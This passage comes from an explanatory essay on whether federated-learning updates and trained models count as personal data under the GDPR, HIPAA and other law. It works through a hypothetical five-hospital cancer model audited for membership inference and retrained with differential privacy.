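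The two regulators ask whether someone could extract information about an individual from the updates that participants exchange. They mainly discuss reconstruction, which they expect to be difficult and often impossible. But a coordinator may be able to confirm that a scan was in the training data without being able to recreate it, so a hospital that tests only for reconstruction could wrongly conclude that no information about an individual can be extracted.

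Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues (2021), in *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, accept that ordinary updates can be personal data, but argue that updates become anonymised data if the hospitals encrypt them and split the decryption key so that no hospital can decrypt anything alone. This is a good argument about the updates, provided that the hospitals don't collude. It doesn't settle whether the finished model is personal data, because somebody has to decrypt the model to use it. Scheibner and colleagues would add noise at that point.

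### When only one party can identify the person

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on a related problem in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments, separating them from the commenters' identities, and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

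According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data may be anonymous for a recipient who can't realistically identify the people it concerns, while remaining personal data for the sender. But the duty to inform those people depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. The sender, the Single Resolution Board, therefore had to tell them about the transfer to Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

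The case concerned a regulation that binds EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

A hospital could use the ruling to argue that its updates are anonymous to the coordinator, which has none of the patients' records. Secure aggregation strengthens this argument. The argument is much weaker if the coordinator is a bank that has a record of a payment it made to another participating bank's customer, because membership inference could link that record to the other bank's update.

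The ruling also gives hospitals a reason to mention the federation and its coordinator in their notices to patients, even if the coordinator can't identify anyone. The comparison between Deloitte and a coordinator is imperfect, because Deloitte received the comments themselves, while a coordinator receives only numbers calculated from records.

### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Data would not necessarily have been personal just because someone could use it to identify a person, so a coordinator without patient records would have found it easier to treat updates as anonymous. In a joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said went beyond the Court's rulings.

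The member states agreed on 21 October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They would still clarify pseudonymisation and when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They also support an exception, with safeguards, for using sensitive data to develop AI.

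The European Parliament saw a first draft of its position on the Digital Omnibus in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), but in late October negotiators were still waiting for it to agree on a position. A federation should plan around the current definition of personal data and check the final wording on identifiability before relying on an old assessment.

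### Who answers for the model

Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles data on a controller's instructions. The EDPB wants the parties to settle these roles before processing begins.

Each hospital is the controller of its own patient records. Hospitals that jointly choose the model's purpose and design are probably *joint controllers* of the training. They need an arrangement stating who informs patients and who answers their requests, but a patient can approach any of them. A patient harmed by unlawful processing can generally claim full compensation from any controller responsible for the harm, and that controller can then recover the others' shares. A careful hospital therefore has a financial reason to check its partners' protections.

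A company that runs the server only on the hospitals' instructions is a processor. If it keeps the updates to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. A bank that coordinates a federation of its competitors usually helps decide the model's purpose, so it can't avoid responsibility by calling itself a technical supplier.

### De-identification under HIPAA

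US hospitals can de-identify patient records under HIPAA in two ways. Under *safe harbor*, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates, contact details and record numbers. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. Under *expert determination*, a qualified expert documents why there is only a very small risk that an expected recipient could identify anyone, even by combining the records with other reasonably available information.

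Safe harbor doesn't prevent membership inference, because blood counts and scan measurements stay in the record. Sarkar and colleagues' attack, for example, worked on de-identified discharge summaries. Under the US health department's guidance, merely knowing about published re-identification methods is not actual knowledge, so a hospital can know that LiRA exists and still satisfy safe harbor.

HIPAA's two de-identification routes were designed for records, and HIPAA no longer restricts records once a hospital has de-identified them. A model trained only on such records is therefore probably outside HIPAA too, even if it leaks membership. A hospital that wants real protection should ask an expert to assess the model itself, including the risk of membership inference. It has another reason to do so if it trained the model on identifiable records. Selling protected health information generally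 requires each patient's authorisation, so if the model counted as such information, selling it could be impossible in practice.

### Britain and US banks

The UK kept the GDPR's basic definition of personal data when it left the EU. The UK regulator's guidance on AI illustrates membership inference with a model that predicts when patients will leave hospital. An attacker could use the model to learn that someone had visited one of the hospitals that supplied its training data. Under the guidance, developers should assess whether people with access to a model could identify anyone in its training data, and should keep up with new attacks. In practice, a British hospital can use much the same evidence as one in the EU to judge whether a model is still personal data.

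In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act restricts how financial institutions share customers' non-public personal information. Its regulations protect even the fact that someone is a bank's customer, which source inference would reveal if it traced a record to that bank. The regulations also exempt aggregate or "blind" data without identifiers such as names and account numbers. A bank could argue that an update fits this exemption. But like safe harbor, the exemption depends on what the bank has removed, so meeting it is weak evidence about what an attacker could infer.

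The Act covers people who use financial services for personal, family or household purposes, which leaves out business customers. The confidentiality rule for suspicious activity reports also protects reports about companies.

### Trading records of firms

Records of a fund's orders or a company's loans usually fall outside the GDPR, because funds and companies are not natural persons. But a record of a sole trader's loan is personal data, and so is an order record that identifies the employee who placed it.

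Firms must rely mainly on confidentiality and contract. Banks and brokers normally owe their clients a duty of confidence, and many also sign non-disclosure agreements. Trade-secret law in the EU and the United States can protect a trading strategy, but only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A fund that let competitors train on a model it knew was leaking might weaken its own claim, but this argument is speculative.

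An ordinary non-disclosure agreement may cover "data" without making clear whether a model or an inference from it counts. The participants' contract should therefore cover updates, saved versions of the model and any conclusion about who was in the training data. It should ban membership tests outside agreed audits, set a date for deleting old versions, and require anyone who finds a leak to tell the others.

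A contract can't stop a participant from secretly testing a saved model on its own computers, and it doesn't bind someone who steals the model. It lets the injured firm claim damages, but only if the firm finds out what happened. Competing brokers therefore need technical protection even where no privacy law requires it.

### A five-hospital cancer model

Suppose five hospitals in the EU want to predict from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. They have records of 10,000 patients who received it. They train a model on 7,000, chosen at random, and keep the other 3,000 for an audit. A university runs the server on their instructions and uses secure aggregation. A software company then asks to buy the model's parameters for a product it will sell to clinics.

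The hospitals are joint controllers and the university is their processor. In the audit, LiRA flags 21 of the 7,000 members and none of the 3,000 non-members. Twenty of those 21 are among the 100 patients the hospitals had already ranked as most exposed.

On average, the test finds only 0.3% of members. It raised no false alarms among 3,000 people, so the hospitals can put the false-positive rate below about 0.1%. Suppose an insurer has a customer's blood results and thinks there is a 1% chance that the customer was in the training data. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, how strongly a flag suggests membership depends on the kind of patient.

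| Patient | Chance of a flag if a member | Likelihood ratio | Insurer's confidence after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 0.3% | 3 | 3% |
| One of the 100 most exposed | 20% | 200 | 67% |

The attack may wrongly flag unusual non-members as members more often than average, so 67% could be too high. Even so, the likelihood is hard to call insignificant for these patients, and the hospitals should treat the model as personal data.

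If the model is personal data, the hospitals could still sell it to a company, but they would need a legal ground for the transfer and one of the GDPR's exceptions for health data. If the company is outside the EU, the rules on international transfers would also apply. The company would become a controller, and the EDPB would expect it to check that the hospitals trained the model lawfully, for example by asking where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement.

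The hospitals could instead keep the model on their own server and sell access to it. That would prevent copying, but a clinic that uses the product has its own patients' names and blood results, and some of those patients may have attended one of the five hospitals. So the company could not safely rely on the SRB ruling to argue that its customers have no means of identifying anyone.

Retraining the model with differential privacy is a better way to achieve anonymity. With an ε of 1 covering all of a patient's records across the five hospitals, and a negligible δ, no membership test could raise the insurer's confidence from 1% to more than about 2.7%. This limit would hold for every patient. The hospitals would have to check that the new model still predicts well enough, then audit it with the same 3,000 people left out. A regulator might still decide that the model is personal data.

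If the retrained model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and any earlier fault in the training should not make its use unlawful. The company and its clinics must still follow the GDPR when they feed new patients' blood tests into it.

The EDPB lists documents that regulators should ideally find. For this model, the file should hold the following:

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
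| Agreement on roles | Each hospital's duties, the university's instructions, and who answers patients |
| Impact assessment | The risks to patients, what membership reveals, and the data protection officers' advice |
| Data record | How each hospital chose its patients, and which fields it removed |
| Threat model | What the university, the company, its clinics and a thief could see, and which blood results they might hold |
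| Training record | The number of patients and parameters, regularisation, ε, δ, the noise settings, and whether the guarantee covers whole patients |
| Audit report | Who tested the model and when, the attacks used, the number of non-members, and separate results for the most exposed patients |
| Information for the company and patients | The protections used, the remaining risks, and the permitted uses |

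The audit report should not name the exposed patients, because the company and outside auditors may read it. The hospitals can keep a separate list of those patients.

The file also needs a review date. The legal test takes account of new technology, so a model that is anonymous when the hospitals sell it may stop being anonymous after someone publishes a better attack. The hospitals can't recall every copy by themselves, so the sale contract should require the company to report suspected leaks and to replace or stop using the model if it fails a later audit.
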